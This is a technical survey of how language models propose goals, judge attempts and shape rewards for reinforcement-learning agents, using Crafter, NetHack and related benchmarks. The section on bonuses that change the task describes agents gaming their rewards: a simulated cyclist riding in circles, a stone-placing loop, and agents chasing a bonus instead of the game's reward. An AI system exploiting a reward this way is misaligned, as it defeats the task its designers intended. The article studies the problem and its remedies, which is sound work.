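# Language models as parts of reinforcement-learning agents: exploration, instruction and goal description

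## Why give a reinforcement-learning agent a language model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize its total numerical reward. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Since about 2020, and on a large scale since 2023, researchers have placed language models inside the agent's training loop, where the model's output affects what the agent tries, what reward it receives or what experience it learns from. The agent is usually a separate, much smaller network that starts with no information about its surroundings. Trial and error works badly for such an agent when rewards are rare, and text contains much information about what is worth trying.

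### The loop, and the game of Crafter

At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment and takes an action. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation and a reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent picks an action from what it observes, and training adjusts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. The quantity that training maximises is the discounted return,

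r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from the present step onwards and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Researchers formalise the whole arrangement as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and γ. The observation often shows only part of the state.

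Crafter, a survival game that Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, is a convenient example. It resembles a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers food and water, sleeps, fights zombies and skeletons, and makes tools from raw materials. Each episode has a new map of 64 by 64 cells, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. The agent observes a colour image (64 by 64 pixels) of the nine by seven cells around the player, with the inventory underneath. It has 17 actions, including moving in four directions, sleeping, placing a table and making a wooden pickaxe.

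The reward comes mainly from 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. The agent earns 1 point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, loses 0.1 for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every health point recovered. An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. The achievements build on one another. *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, describes them as a technology tree seven levels deep. To collect a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe, which it makes from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. Building the furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe made at a table.

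### Why random trial fails

A sparse reward arrives only after a long series of right actions. Suppose a reward requires eight particular actions in order, and the agent has ten options at every step. An agent acting at random gets the sequence right with probability (1/10)⁸, or once in 100 million tries, and a ninth required action would make that once in a billion. Most games are easier than this because many different sequences of actions lead to the same goal. Crafter is easier still because it rewards intermediate achievements. Even so, Hafner's random agent rarely got beyond the first few. The table gives the share of episodes in which each player reached each step on the way to a diamond.

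| Achievement | Random actions | Novelty bonus only | DreamerV2, with reward | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Place table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Make wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53% |
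| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26% |
| Collect diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12% |

DreamerV2 was the best of the three reward-trained agents that Hafner tested in 2021. The figures for the artificial agents cover all episodes in one million training steps, so they measure how fast an agent learns as well as how much it achieves. When training was extended to 50 million steps, DreamerV2 made iron tools on rare occasions.

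Sparse reward makes it hard for an agent to learn from failure. As Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, all unsuccessful attempts have the same return, so the agent cannot tell which ones came closer to success. When it does succeed, it still has to work out which of its many actions mattered, a difficulty known as credit assignment.

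### Novelty bonuses and the noisy television

One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent gets for useful exploration on top of the task's own reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), using a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone did not find it in any trial. An agent that also received a bonus for reaching situations whose outcome it predicted badly typically learned to reach the goal every time.

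The simplest such bonus counts visits. If the agent has been in a state n times, it earns something like 1/√n for going there again. Counting breaks down when observations are images, because almost every image is new in some detail. Random network distillation, from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaces the count with a prediction error. It uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ trains on the observations the agent has collected, and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the remaining error,

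‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks make smaller prediction errors on inputs similar to those they trained on, so a bonus based on a network's error rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar places. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, an agent with this bonus averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it and 4,753 for an average human player.

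Prediction error is an imperfect measure of novelty, though, because it is also high where outcomes are random. An agent rewarded for prediction error can collect reward indefinitely by watching television static, since each picture is unpredictable from the last. In the maze study, Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment by adding a television and an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

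Random network distillation was meant to avoid rewarding an agent for seeking out random events it can't predict. Its predictor has to match a fixed, deterministic function of the current observation. The design helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a bonus for mispredicting the next observation moved back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could not reliably predict which side of the doorway it would end up on.

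Later experiments suggest that the protection is only partial. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, gave agents in a simple driving task an extra action that replaced the observation with random numbers, and measured coverage, the share of the state space each agent visited. Coverage under random network distillation fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. In a grid-world test in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with the same bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television as an agent pursuing a goal. A likely reason is that every frame of static is a new input, and the predictor's error falls only after a great many of them. Hou and colleagues instead reward learning progress, which is how much the agent's predictions have improved since the last update. Static produces no lasting improvement,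 and their agent's coverage fell only from 76.5% to 67.0%.

An agent that filters out noise can still pursue novelty that is learnable but useless. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that tries every possible arrangement of the furniture. The Crafter figures are consistent with this. The agent with only a novelty bonus drank water in 52.1% of episodes, against 9.3% for random actions, but its overall score, a geometric mean over all 22 achievements, was 2.0% against 1.6%. People, by contrast, approach an unfamiliar game with common knowledge of a kind that is plentiful in text. Du and colleagues note that players assume that keys open doors and that snakes may be enemies, and that they explore much less well when the game's designers disguise such objects.

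### Goals stated in words

An agent needs a way to pursue different goals in order to use this kind of knowledge, and a goal-conditioned policy provides one. An ordinary policy π(a | o) gives the probability of each action a for an observation o. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | o, g) also takes a goal g as input, so the same network can walk towards a tree under one goal and towards a lake under another. The agent receives a reward only when it achieves g. A goal can be a picture of the desired scene or a set of coordinates, but a sentence has some advantages over both. People can write one without training, and it can leave out details that do not matter ("collect wood" does not specify which tree). Its words also recur in other sentences, so what the agent learns about "red" or "grow" can carry over to goals it has never practised.

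Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built an agent around that last advantage. Their agent, IMAGINE, can move around a small two-dimensional world, grasp objects, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. It receives no external reward. After each episode, a program standing in for a parent describes in simple sentences what the agent achieved, for example "grasp red lion". The agent uses these descriptions to train a reward function, a classifier that predicts whether a given sentence fits the final scene, and then trains its policy on the classifier's outputs. It also uses hindsight relabelling, treating a past attempt as practice at whatever goal it did achieve.

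IMAGINE then invents goals by swapping words. If the agent has heard both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, and from "grasp green tree" it forms "grow green tree". The parent program's descriptions never include growing plants. Before the agent started inventing goals, it brought plants food and water equally often, as it would for animals, although only water works. The learned classifier had generalised better than the policy and gave reward only for water, so practising the invented goals led the agent to bring more water. On test goals that the parent program never described, the success rate averaged 76% with invented goals and 51% without them.

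Only 45% of the invented goals were achievable. For example, "Grow red lamp" is grammatical but impossible, and the agent responded to such goals by trying to feed the furniture. These errors did little harm, since a hypothetical generator that proposed only achievable goals, and missed none of the test goals, did about as well. When Colas and colleagues made the generator even less precise, the gain on unfamiliar goals disappeared, although the agent still explored more than one without invented goals. The gain also depended on the policy's design. A network that processed each object separately benefited from the invented goals, while one that took in the whole scene at once scored 15% with them and 17% without.

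IMAGINE deliberately contained no pretrained language model, because it was designed to study an agent that begins without prior knowledge, as a child does. This limited its range of language. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), a later discussion of agents that set their own goals, describes its sentences as simplified and pattern-based. Its word-swapping rule can also produce impossible goals, such as growing a lamp. In ELLM, the 2023 system of Du and colleagues, a pretrained language model suggests the goals instead.

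### When a bonus changes the task

Every method so far adds a reward that the task itself does not contain, and the agent maximises the total. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. Something similar could happen in Crafter if a designer gave the player 0.5 points for every stone it placed. A player that could stay alive might place a stone and dig it up again for all 10,000 steps of an episode, earning up to 2,500 points, while all 22 achievements together are worth only 22.

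Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, add the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy for the new reward is then also the best policy for the old one, whatever Φ is. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the potential of the final state is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

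In Klassen's example, which has no discounting, each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If every step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward is worth 2 and a step back −1, so each round trip earns 1 point and the agent has no reason to reach the goal. If the potential instead rises by 3 with each position, a step back also loses 3, and a round trip loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus. Crafter's own health reward comes close to this form. Without discounting, it equals the change in a potential of 0.1 per health point, so a player gains nothing by getting hurt and healing.

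Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further knowledge of the particular environment, a bonus of any other form may change the best policy. Novelty bonuses generally take another form. On Montezuma's Revenge, once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Rewards written by language models usually fall outside the safe form as well. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states this of its own generated rewards and warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. A bonus given once per milestone cannot accumulate in that way, but it can still change the best policy.

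Some methods recover the guarantee. Müller and Kudenko use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to pick which of two images is closer to the goal. They train the potential Φ on these comparisons and set it to zero in terminal states. Mistaken comparisons then slow learning but don't change which policy is best. Another method, one of several that *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews, shrinks the bonus to zero by the end of training. All these guarantees concern the best possible policy. An agent with a limited number of steps may never find that policy, and a badly wrong potential can lead it to search in the wrong places for a long time.

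### Five uses of a language model

A language model can enter the loop in five ways, and Crafter can illustrate each of them.

- Proposing goals: the model reads a description of the player's surroundings and suggests what to try next, such as chopping down the tree in view.
- Judging: the model looks at an attempt, or at two attempts side by side, and its verdict becomes a reward.
- Describing: the model puts into words what the agent did, so that an episode that failed to produce a pickaxe can still serve as an example of collecting wood.
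- Instructing: the model breaks a task such as "get a diamond" into steps and tells the agent which to carry out.
- Imagining: the model predicts what would happen after an action, and the agent learns from the predicted experience without playing the game.

*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identifies four roles for the language model. An information processor extracts useful features from observations or translates free-form language into a simpler code. A reward designer outputs reward values or writes a program that computes them. A decision-maker chooses actions or narrows the options. A generator predicts trajectories for the agent to learn from, or explains the agent's policy to people.

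Judging corresponds closely to Cao and colleagues' reward designer, and imagining to the predictive half of their generator. Instructing overlaps with their decision-maker, a role that also includes systems in which the language model is itself the policy. Describing has no exact counterpart, because the information processor prepares what the agent takes in, whereas a description of a finished attempt becomes part of the training data. Proposing goals has no role of its own either. Cao and colleagues place a Minecraft system whose language model drafts sequences of subgoals under the generator, and a method that derives auxiliary objectives from a general instruction under the reward designer. The five-way division separates proposing goals from judging because their errors have different effects. An impossible goal such as "grow red lamp" wastes practice, but if the judge then reports that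 the lamp has grown, the agent receives reward for whatever it was doing.

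## How does a language model choose goals for an agent to explore?

In ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), Du and colleagues first train the agent for several million steps without the game's own reward. During this stage, the agent learns only from achieving goals that the language model suggests. The researchers wanted these goals to be varied, to make sense to a person (chopping a tree, but not drinking one) and to be feasible in the agent's current situation.

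### One step of ELLM

In Crafter, each step of training runs as follows.

1. A captioner lists in words the objects in view, the inventory and any problem with the player's health, such as hunger.
2. A prompt gives the language model this caption, eight permitted verbs and the question "What do you do?", after two worked examples that show the format of an answer. The model was Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code as well as text.
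3. The model returns a list of goals, and a filter removes any that the agent has already achieved in the current episode.
4. The agent acts, and a second captioner describes the event.
5. SentenceBERT, a smaller language model, converts the event's caption and each goal into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for sentences with similar meanings.
6. The program compares the caption with every goal, and the agent earns a reward if the best match is close enough.

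The comparison uses cosine similarity. For a caption c and a goal g with embeddings E(c) and E(g), it is

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

which equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. With goals g₁ to g_k and a threshold T, the reward is

r = maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) if this maximum exceeds T, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent is facing a tree, with a cow and some grass nearby, and T is 0.9 (the numbers are illustrative). The model suggests "chop tree", "attack cow" and "chop grass". The agent has already chopped grass in this episode, so the filter removes that goal. The agent then chops the tree, and the caption "chop tree" has a similarity of 1.0 to the goal "chop tree" and 0.35 to "attack cow", so the reward is 1.0. If the agent chops the tree again, the filter has already removed "chop tree", and the best remaining match is 0.35. This is below T, so the reward is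 0. When Du and colleagues removed the filter, the agent learned to repeat a small set of easy goals.

The policy can be conditioned on the goals or learn from the reward alone. Seeing the goals gave the agent no significant advantage during this first phase. Du and colleagues think the agent could infer the likely goals from its surroundings.

### What the agents learned

ELLM agents learned to unlock about 6 of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode. With an oracle that suggested only sensible, currently feasible goals and rewarded them without error, agents unlocked about 9. Agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than 3. One of these earned a reward the first time it tried each combination of verb and object in an episode, sensible or not. Like ELLM, it earned nothing for repetition, but it had no language model to pick out sensible goals, so its lower score is good evidence that the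 language model's choice of goals mattered.

Du and colleagues then tested whether this experience helped with seven specific tasks, such as making a wooden sword. Continuing to train the same network on a new task worked badly. Rewards became rarer, and the agents often forgot what they had learned, including how to move and interact with objects. Training a new agent and taking half of its random exploratory actions from the old policy worked better. With this approach, ELLM was the only method that had some success on all seven tasks, although results varied widely between tasks and between runs.

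### Senseless goals and missing goals

Du and colleagues sorted the goals that the model suggested, and those for which the agent earned a reward, into four types.

| Type of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Not feasible in the situation | Make a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | Mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
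| Impossible in the game | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% |

Goals that defied common sense made up twice as large a share of the rewards as of the suggestions, because the agent only had to attempt the action in front of the right object to be rewarded. For example, an agent that chose "mine grass" while facing grass earned a false positive reward, although nothing happened to the grass. Goals that did not fit the situation rarely earned rewards, usually because the object was not there. Placing lava could not earn one either, because no action corresponded to it. Most of the model's errors therefore went unrewarded.

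These rewards seem to have done limited harm. Du and colleagues also tested a prompt with more instructions and fewer example goals. The share of good suggestions fell to 34.1%, and goals against common sense rose to 54.8% of those rewarded. The agent's performance still held up, probably because each senseless goal could earn a reward only once per episode. The original prompt's two examples had contained seven sensible goals, including six of the ten good goals for which the agent earned rewards, so the researchers had supplied part of the common sense themselves. The test is relevant to this concern too, because the new prompt contained only two example goals.

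A missing goal can do more damage. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which is required for every step after the table on the way to a diamond. An agent with no other source of reward gets nothing for making one, however long it trains. Du and colleagues propose adding a novelty bonus, or telling the model about the agent's past achievements, so that exploration does not depend entirely on the model's list.

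Missed goals also mattered in Housekeep, a simulated household in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where people would keep them. Du and colleagues asked another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, to answer yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place. Across four rooms, the model rejected between 87.6% and 94.0% of the wrong placements and accepted 85.7%, 87.5%, 50% and 66.7% of the correct ones. Each room has few correct placements, so rejecting even one removes a large part of the task. ELLM did better than the novelty methods in three of the four rooms, and its success rates were much higher in the first two, where the model accepted more than 85% of the correct placements. Some of the model's errors were arguable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table.

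### What ELLM received for free

The captions in these experiments came from the simulator. The captioner read the contents of each visible cell from the game's internal state, and each event's caption was the name of the action the agent had chosen. Robots and ordinary video games don't provide these cell contents or action names.

Du and colleagues therefore also trained a captioner on images, using 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. Its sentences were more varied ("You built a sword out of wood"), so they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. The resulting reward missed 11% of achievements on average. It always missed chopping grass, because people had described the outcome, collecting a sapling, rather than the action. False positives were common between goals that shared a word. For example, chopping a tree usually counted as chopping grass too. ELLM's performance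 fell but remained relatively good over three runs. This version still relied on the simulator, because the captioner described only events in which the action had succeeded.

Du and colleagues also changed the game itself. In the original Crafter, a single action called "do" attacks a zombie, eats a plant or drinks water, depending on what the player faces. They replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, which increased the number of actions from 17 to 260 and included drinking a furnace. They argue that the original action already contains human knowledge that a real environment would not supply. But the change also creates many nonsensical actions for a language model to rule out. In a later test on a faithful copy of the original game, ELLM scored only slightly higher than an agent without a language model. Du and colleagues also made two smaller changes that made the game easier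 for every method. They increased the damage the player did to enemies and reduced the wood needed for a table from two pieces to one. Undoing these two changes had little effect and did not change the ranking of the methods.

### Goals inside a learned world model

ELLM compares the current list of goals with a single real event. In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024) used imagined events instead, so that a suggestion could guide a longer series of actions. Their system, DLLM, has a world model, a network that learns from the agent's experience to predict what the environment will do next. The policy trains on 15-step rollouts imagined by the world model, which predicts images, rewards and the embedding of a caption for each imagined event.

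In Crafter, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 supplies five goals every ten steps. At step t of an imagined rollout, the agent earns

r_t = α Σₖ w_t,ₖ iₖ

where w_t,ₖ is the cosine similarity between the predicted caption and goal k, if it exceeds 0.5. Each goal counts only at the first step in the rollout that matches it. The factor iₖ measures how unfamiliar the goal is, and α sets the overall size of the bonus. To calculate iₖ, Liu and colleagues apply random network distillation to the goal's sentence, so a goal that the model suggests again and again pays less over time. An agent could thus learn from one rollout that walking to a tree, chopping it and placing a table leads to a suggested goal several steps later.

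After one million steps in Crafter, DLLM with GPT-4 scored 26.4%. DreamerV3, a leading world-model agent without a language model, scored 14.5%, and the best of the other trained agents scored 21.8%. After five million steps, DLLM reached 38.1%, while human experts score 50.5%. DLLM's gain over DreamerV3 was smaller in Minecraft. On a task with 12 milestones, ending in a diamond, DLLM averaged a reward of 10.0 and DreamerV3 averaged 9.1.

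DLLM performed significantly worse when the language model received no information about the player's situation, but it kept some advantage over other recent methods. The language model could apparently suggest some useful goals from a general description of the game alone. Doubling α made performance collapse, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the agent pursued the bonus at the expense of the game's own reward. Rewarding the same goal repeatedly within a rollout also lowered performance, as it had in ELLM.

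Results from two environments suggest that an agent can tolerate many wrong suggestions if enough useful ones come with them. In Crafter, GPT-4 suggested more goals that did not fit the player's situation than GPT-3.5 did (38.8% against 20.6%), but also more that were both achievable and new in that episode (38.2% against 17.4%). The agents' scores after five million steps were almost equal, at 38.1% and 37.6%. In HomeGrid, a small simulated house where each situation has a definite right answer, only 66.9% of GPT-4's goals were correct even with full information about the objects, but the agent still did about as well as one that always received correct instructions.

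### Learning progress

The prompts in ELLM and DLLM describe the agent's surroundings but not its abilities. A goal can be sensible and feasible and still be a waste of practice, because the agent has already mastered it or is nowhere near ready for it. Learning progress is a measure of the practice worth doing. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it for a goal g as

LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) − P_t(g)

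where P_t(g) is the probability that the policy at episode t achieves g, and k is a number of further episodes. Both mastered and impossible goals have a learning progress of zero. Future success is unknown, so most methods substitute the recent past, P_t(g) − P_{t−k}(g).

Even recent progress is hard to measure when there are many goals. Testing 25,000 goals once each after every 1,000 episodes would take 25 times as many episodes as the training itself. Recording the outcomes of goals that the agent practises takes no extra episodes, but it misses any improvement that carries over to goals the agent has not tried. Experts can group similar goals if they know in advance which ones are similar.

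MAGELLAN trains a language model to predict the agent's success instead. The model reads the goal and the starting scene, and a small network on top of it outputs an estimated probability of success, C(g). Training uses the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent episodes. The program also keeps earlier versions of the estimator and calculates

ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

Because the score uses an absolute value, the agent also practices goals it is forgetting. If the estimate for "grow carrot" has risen from 0.15 to 0.40, its score is 0.25. A mastered goal whose estimate has moved from 0.97 to 0.98 scores 0.01. The agent picks some goals at random, a share that falls from 100% to 20%, and picks the rest in proportion to their scores. Because the model represents related goals in similar ways, success at growing carrots also raises its estimate for growing tomatoes. This transfer depends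 on training the language model itself. Gaven and colleagues got poor results when they froze it and trained only the small network.

Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text world based on IMAGINE's. Their agent was Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters, which they trained by reinforcement learning. The agent needs water to grow a plant, a grown plant to grow a herbivore, and a grown herbivore to grow a carnivore. In a set of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping an object, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. Recognising the impossible goals takes some understanding of the rules. For example, "Grow lion" is impossible in a scene that contains a baby lion, a baby cow and a carrot seed but no water.

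Within 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a 90% success rate in every category. A version with expert groups learned faster, mainly because the experts had put all the impossible goals into a separate group. On goals outside the training set, MAGELLAN's predictions differed from the agent's actual success rate by 0.11 on average. The error was 0.09 with expert groups and 0.53 for a method that kept separate records for each goal and had no records for new goals. For carnivores, however, MAGELLAN's error was 0.30.

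In another experiment, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent was then making progress on some category of goals, MAGELLAN adapted faster than the other method without expert groups. If it was making no progress anywhere, all the estimates were equally uninformative, and the method with expert groups found new learnable goals first. MAGELLAN also chooses goals from a fixed list rather than inventing them, and the evidence for it comes from one small world in which everything is already text.

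### Predicting which goals lead to others

A learning-progress score cannot distinguish between goals the agent has never achieved. Placing a furnace scores zero whether the agent needs only a few more minutes of practice or has not yet learned to chop wood. The score also doesn't measure what a skill is useful for. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, used a language model to address both problems. They worked in Craftax, a much larger game in the style of Crafter, with 256 goals stated in words.

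Before training starts, Pappalardo and colleagues ask Gemini 3.7 Flash two kinds of question. The first is whether learning goal s would help the agent achieve goal t or make practice on t more productive. They ask this five times for every pair of goals and use the share of positive answers as the strength of a link from s to t. The second is which one to three goals the agent should be able to achieve before practice on a new goal is likely to be productive. The model can also answer that the agent can learn the new goal from scratch.

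The first set of answers gives each goal m a downstream potential D(m), which measures how much it should help with other goals that matter and that the agent has not yet mastered. The priority of the goal is then

S(m) = √|LP(m)| × [w(m) + D(m)]

where w(m) is the importance of the goal itself, and the program rescales w and D to make them comparable. Suppose the only goal that matters is holding 64 pieces of wood. A goal with a full-strength link to it gets a potential of 0.3, and a goal two such links away gets 0.3², or 0.09. Progress on collecting 32 pieces now counts for something even while the agent has never held 64.

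The second set of answers gives a feasibility score for goals the agent has rarely or never achieved. If the model named "32 wood" as the only sign of readiness for "64 wood", and the agent collects 32 pieces in 60% of its attempts, the feasibility score for "64 wood" is 0.6. In training, 80% of goals are chosen by priority score, 10% by feasibility score and 10% at random.

When only one goal mattered, the language model's estimates greatly improved success on three of the four goals tested. After about 1.5 billion steps, the agent using them reached the dungeon in 44% of episodes, compared with 2% for an agent guided by learning progress alone. The rates were 17% and 0% for collecting 64 pieces of wood, and 79% and 0% for placing a furnace. Both agents learned to defeat a skeleton about equally well, but the one using the estimates learned sooner. An agent that practised only the target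 goal had no success on any of the four at the end of training. Results varied substantially across the five runs of each experiment.

Most of the benefit came from downstream potential, and feasibility scores mainly made some improvements appear earlier. Pappalardo and colleagues also shuffled the names of the goals in the network of links, and part of the benefit remained. In the successful furnace runs, the shuffled links happened to give a high value to obtaining a wooden pickaxe, the goal that Codex never suggested to ELLM's agent. Giving a high value to one crucial prerequisite may therefore matter more than getting all the links right.

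When all 256 goals mattered equally, the language model's estimates made learning somewhat faster but hardly changed the final result. They helped more when the agent could use its behaviour for one goal as a subroutine while pursuing another, because knowing that one skill leads to another is more useful if the agent can reuse the first. Average success was then 31.3%, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone, and the agent achieved 41.3% of the goals at least occasionally, compared with 31.6%. *HERAKLES* (2025) addresses a similar problem. As goals combine more actions, each takes longer to master and progress stalls, so its agent learns a high-level and a low-level policy together.

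OMNI and SIMA 2 also combine a language model with information about the agent's progress, but Pappalardo and colleagues point out that such systems do not model how practice on one task affects learning on another. Their own method, however, consults the language model only before training, so the links stay the same even if the agent's experience contradicts them. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) argues that most methods of this kind describe the candidate tasks but not the learner's progress. It instead uses a model that accepts images to inspect the current policy's behaviour and help choose the next task.

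### The cost of asking

Querying a language model for goals at every step is slow and expensive. Each of ELLM's queries took 0.02 seconds, so the queries for a run of five million steps would have taken 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars. Du and colleagues avoided most of these queries by storing the answers and reusing them when the same captions recurred. By the end of their experiments, new runs needed almost no queries. DLLM used larger models but queried them less often. Its queries took 0.75 of the 10.75 days of training in Crafter, and 7.5 of the 16.5 days in Minecraft.

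One way to avoid repeated queries is to have the language model write a program that chooses the goals. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SGRL that does this. DeepSeek-R1 writes a Python function that takes a text description of the situation and returns three goals with priorities. The language model revises the priorities every two million steps. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the actions relevant to each goal, and the agent mostly avoids other actions during part of its training. Qi and colleagues tested SGRL on Craftax-Classic, a faster copy of Crafter, against ELLM, AdaRefiner (which uses feedback from the agent to improve the prompt) and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm without a language model. The times in the table are calculated from the reported speeds.

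| Method | Score after 5 million steps | Steps per second | Time for 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRL | 33.8% | 1,850 | 45 minutes |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5% | 30 | 46 hours |
| ELLM | 28.4% | 90 | 15 hours |
| PPO alone | 24.8% | 13,530 | 6 minutes |

SGRL was the only one of the four to collect a diamond within five million steps. The priorities contributed most to its performance, and without them its score after ten million steps fell from 43.9% to 35.3%. ELLM's lead over PPO was small compared with the variation between PPO's runs, although Qi and colleagues queried its language model only every 200 steps to save time. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps also favours the slower ones. In the 45 minutes SGRL needs, PPO alone could take about 37 million steps. The language model is most clearly worth using where steps in the environment are slow or expensive, as for a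 physical robot.

Pappalardo and colleagues' method needs about 480 queries per type of agent, regardless of how long training lasts, and every run with that type of agent can reuse the answers. *SCOPE* (2025) also uses a language model as a one-time teacher, in a text-based crafting game. The subgoals it obtained were hard for people to interpret, but carefully designed subgoals raised the success rate by only 2%.

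Language models can also guide exploration without naming any goals. In *LLM-Explorer*, Hao, Song and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o mini a description of a game, a sample of the agent's recent actions and its latest score, but no captions of the screen. After each episode, the model sets the probability of each action for the moments when the agent explores at random. This raised the mean score on 15 Atari games, relative to human play, by 37% and the median by 14%, which suggests that a few games account for much of the gain. In Freeway, the score rose from 17.8% to 69.7% of the human level. Hao and colleagues chose games on which the basic algorithm already learned reliably, so the results are weak evidence about games with sparse rewards. In the three games for which they report token use, a run used about 360,000 to 490,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and GPT-4o mini led to higher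 scores than the larger GPT-4o. Hao and colleagues speculate that the larger model favored particular actions too strongly and left the agent too little randomness.

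## How does a language model's judgement become a reward?

ELLM rewards an agent for matching a goal that a language model suggested beforehand. Researchers can also show the model a description of what has happened and ask whether it was good. The model then doesn't have to list every useful event in advance. It may well rate "You made a wooden pickaxe" as progress even if it would never have suggested that goal.

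*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) built a reward from such judgements for NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player explores levels newly generated for each game, fights monsters and looks for stairs to deeper levels. NetHack prints a short message on about 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", and these messages serve as captions. The language model receives only the messages and never chooses an action, so it doesn't need to understand the controls or the map. When the researchers had the language model play the game directly, it made no progress, although they did little to tune its prompt.

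### Motif's three phases

In the first phase, Klissarov and colleagues collected judgements from a language model. They trained ordinary reinforcement-learning agents to maximise the game's score for a billion steps, and saved 100 episodes after every 100 million steps so that the data included both poor and better play. They did this ten times with different random seeds. From about 10 million saved observations they drew 500,000 pairs. They then asked Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, which message in each pair was more likely to mean progress in the game. The model wrote down what it knew about NetHack, analysed the two messages, and then answered 1, 2 or None. One sentence in the prompt gave hints about good play, such as killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs.

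The second phase fits a reward model, a small network that reads a message m and outputs a number r(m). Asking Llama 2 about billions of game steps would take far too long, and the small network takes its place. The numbers have to agree with the recorded preferences. For two messages a and b, the reward model's probability of preferring a is

P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Training minimises the average of the following loss over all pairs:

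- −log P(a ≻ b) if Llama 2 chose a
- −log P(b ≻ a) if Llama 2 chose b
- −½ [log P(a ≻ b) + log P(b ≻ a)] if Llama 2 chose neither

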